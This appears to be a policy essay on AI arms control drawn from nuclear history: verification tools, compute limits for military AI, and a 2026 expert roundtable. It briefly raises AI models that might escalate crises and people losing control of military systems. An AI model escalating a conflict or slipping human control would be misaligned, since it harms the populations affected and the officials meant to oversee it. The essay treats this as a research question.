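Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI researchers must take a leading role in arms control because the existing experts don't have the tools for it. Their best example is the 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles. The banned Soviet SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 looked the same from the outside, so inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. No comparable instrument can yet show whether an AI model would escalate a crisis, and methods for reading a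 model's internal workings are too immature to convince a suspicious rival.

They want researchers to develop verification tools, study how AI systems from rival states could cooperate, and measure when people start to lose control of military systems. They also suggest limiting compute for military AI alone. Their hypothesis, which they say needs testing, is that compute predicts danger better for military AI than for AI in general. There are reasons to doubt this. For example, the chatbot behind the false report about the Chinese ship would have needed very little compute to answer.

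Their main argument has some historical support. In 1958 Soviet and Western scientists met in Geneva and outlined a system for detecting nuclear tests. Five years later their governments banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground, partly because they could not agree on inspections. Researchers can make an agreement possible, but governments still have to want it. New START expired even though its inspection methods had worked.

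Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge that the Biological Weapons Convention is a discouraging precedent, since it still has no formal verification system after decades of talks. Like AI, biology involves private companies, research spread around the world, and work that serves both peaceful and military purposes. Leading AI researchers also often work for companies that sell to armed forces, so other countries may not see them as neutral.

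### Lessons from the February 2026 roundtable

On 10 February 2026, the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute, which funded the event, brought together more than 60 people from government, industry and research to discuss what AI policy could learn from the nuclear age. Participants found the comparison informative but incomplete. Several objected to Washington's habit of treating the Manhattan Project as a model, because the government is not the main builder of AI and can't control it through secrecy.

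Participants doubted that anyone could create a full AI equivalent of the nuclear non-proliferation system, and preferred to start with small agreements, voluntary commitments by companies and regular meetings between experts. They also wanted policymakers to stop discussing "AI" as a single thing and to specify the system, its task and the role of the people involved. This advice is sensible, partly because it requires little of governments, but none of these steps would stop a state determined to build a dangerous system.

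In his essay for the meeting, Panda also argues that some of the most dangerous moments of the nuclear age, including the Cuban missile crisis, owed more to misperception, poor communication and badly run organisations than to the weapons themselves. He therefore wants attention to the safety culture of the organisations that deploy AI, as well as to the models. He also recommends vetting people who operate sensitive AI systems, as the United States vets those who handle nuclear weapons.

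Panda also doubts that AI will have a "Hiroshima moment" after which the whole world knows what has arrived. Even nuclear breakthroughs were not always obvious. American aircraft detected traces of the first Soviet test in 1949, but analysts argued about what the samples meant, and President Truman seems to have remained doubtful for years. A breakthrough in AI might leave no such traces, so governments that wait for an unmistakable event before tracking chips could easily start too late.
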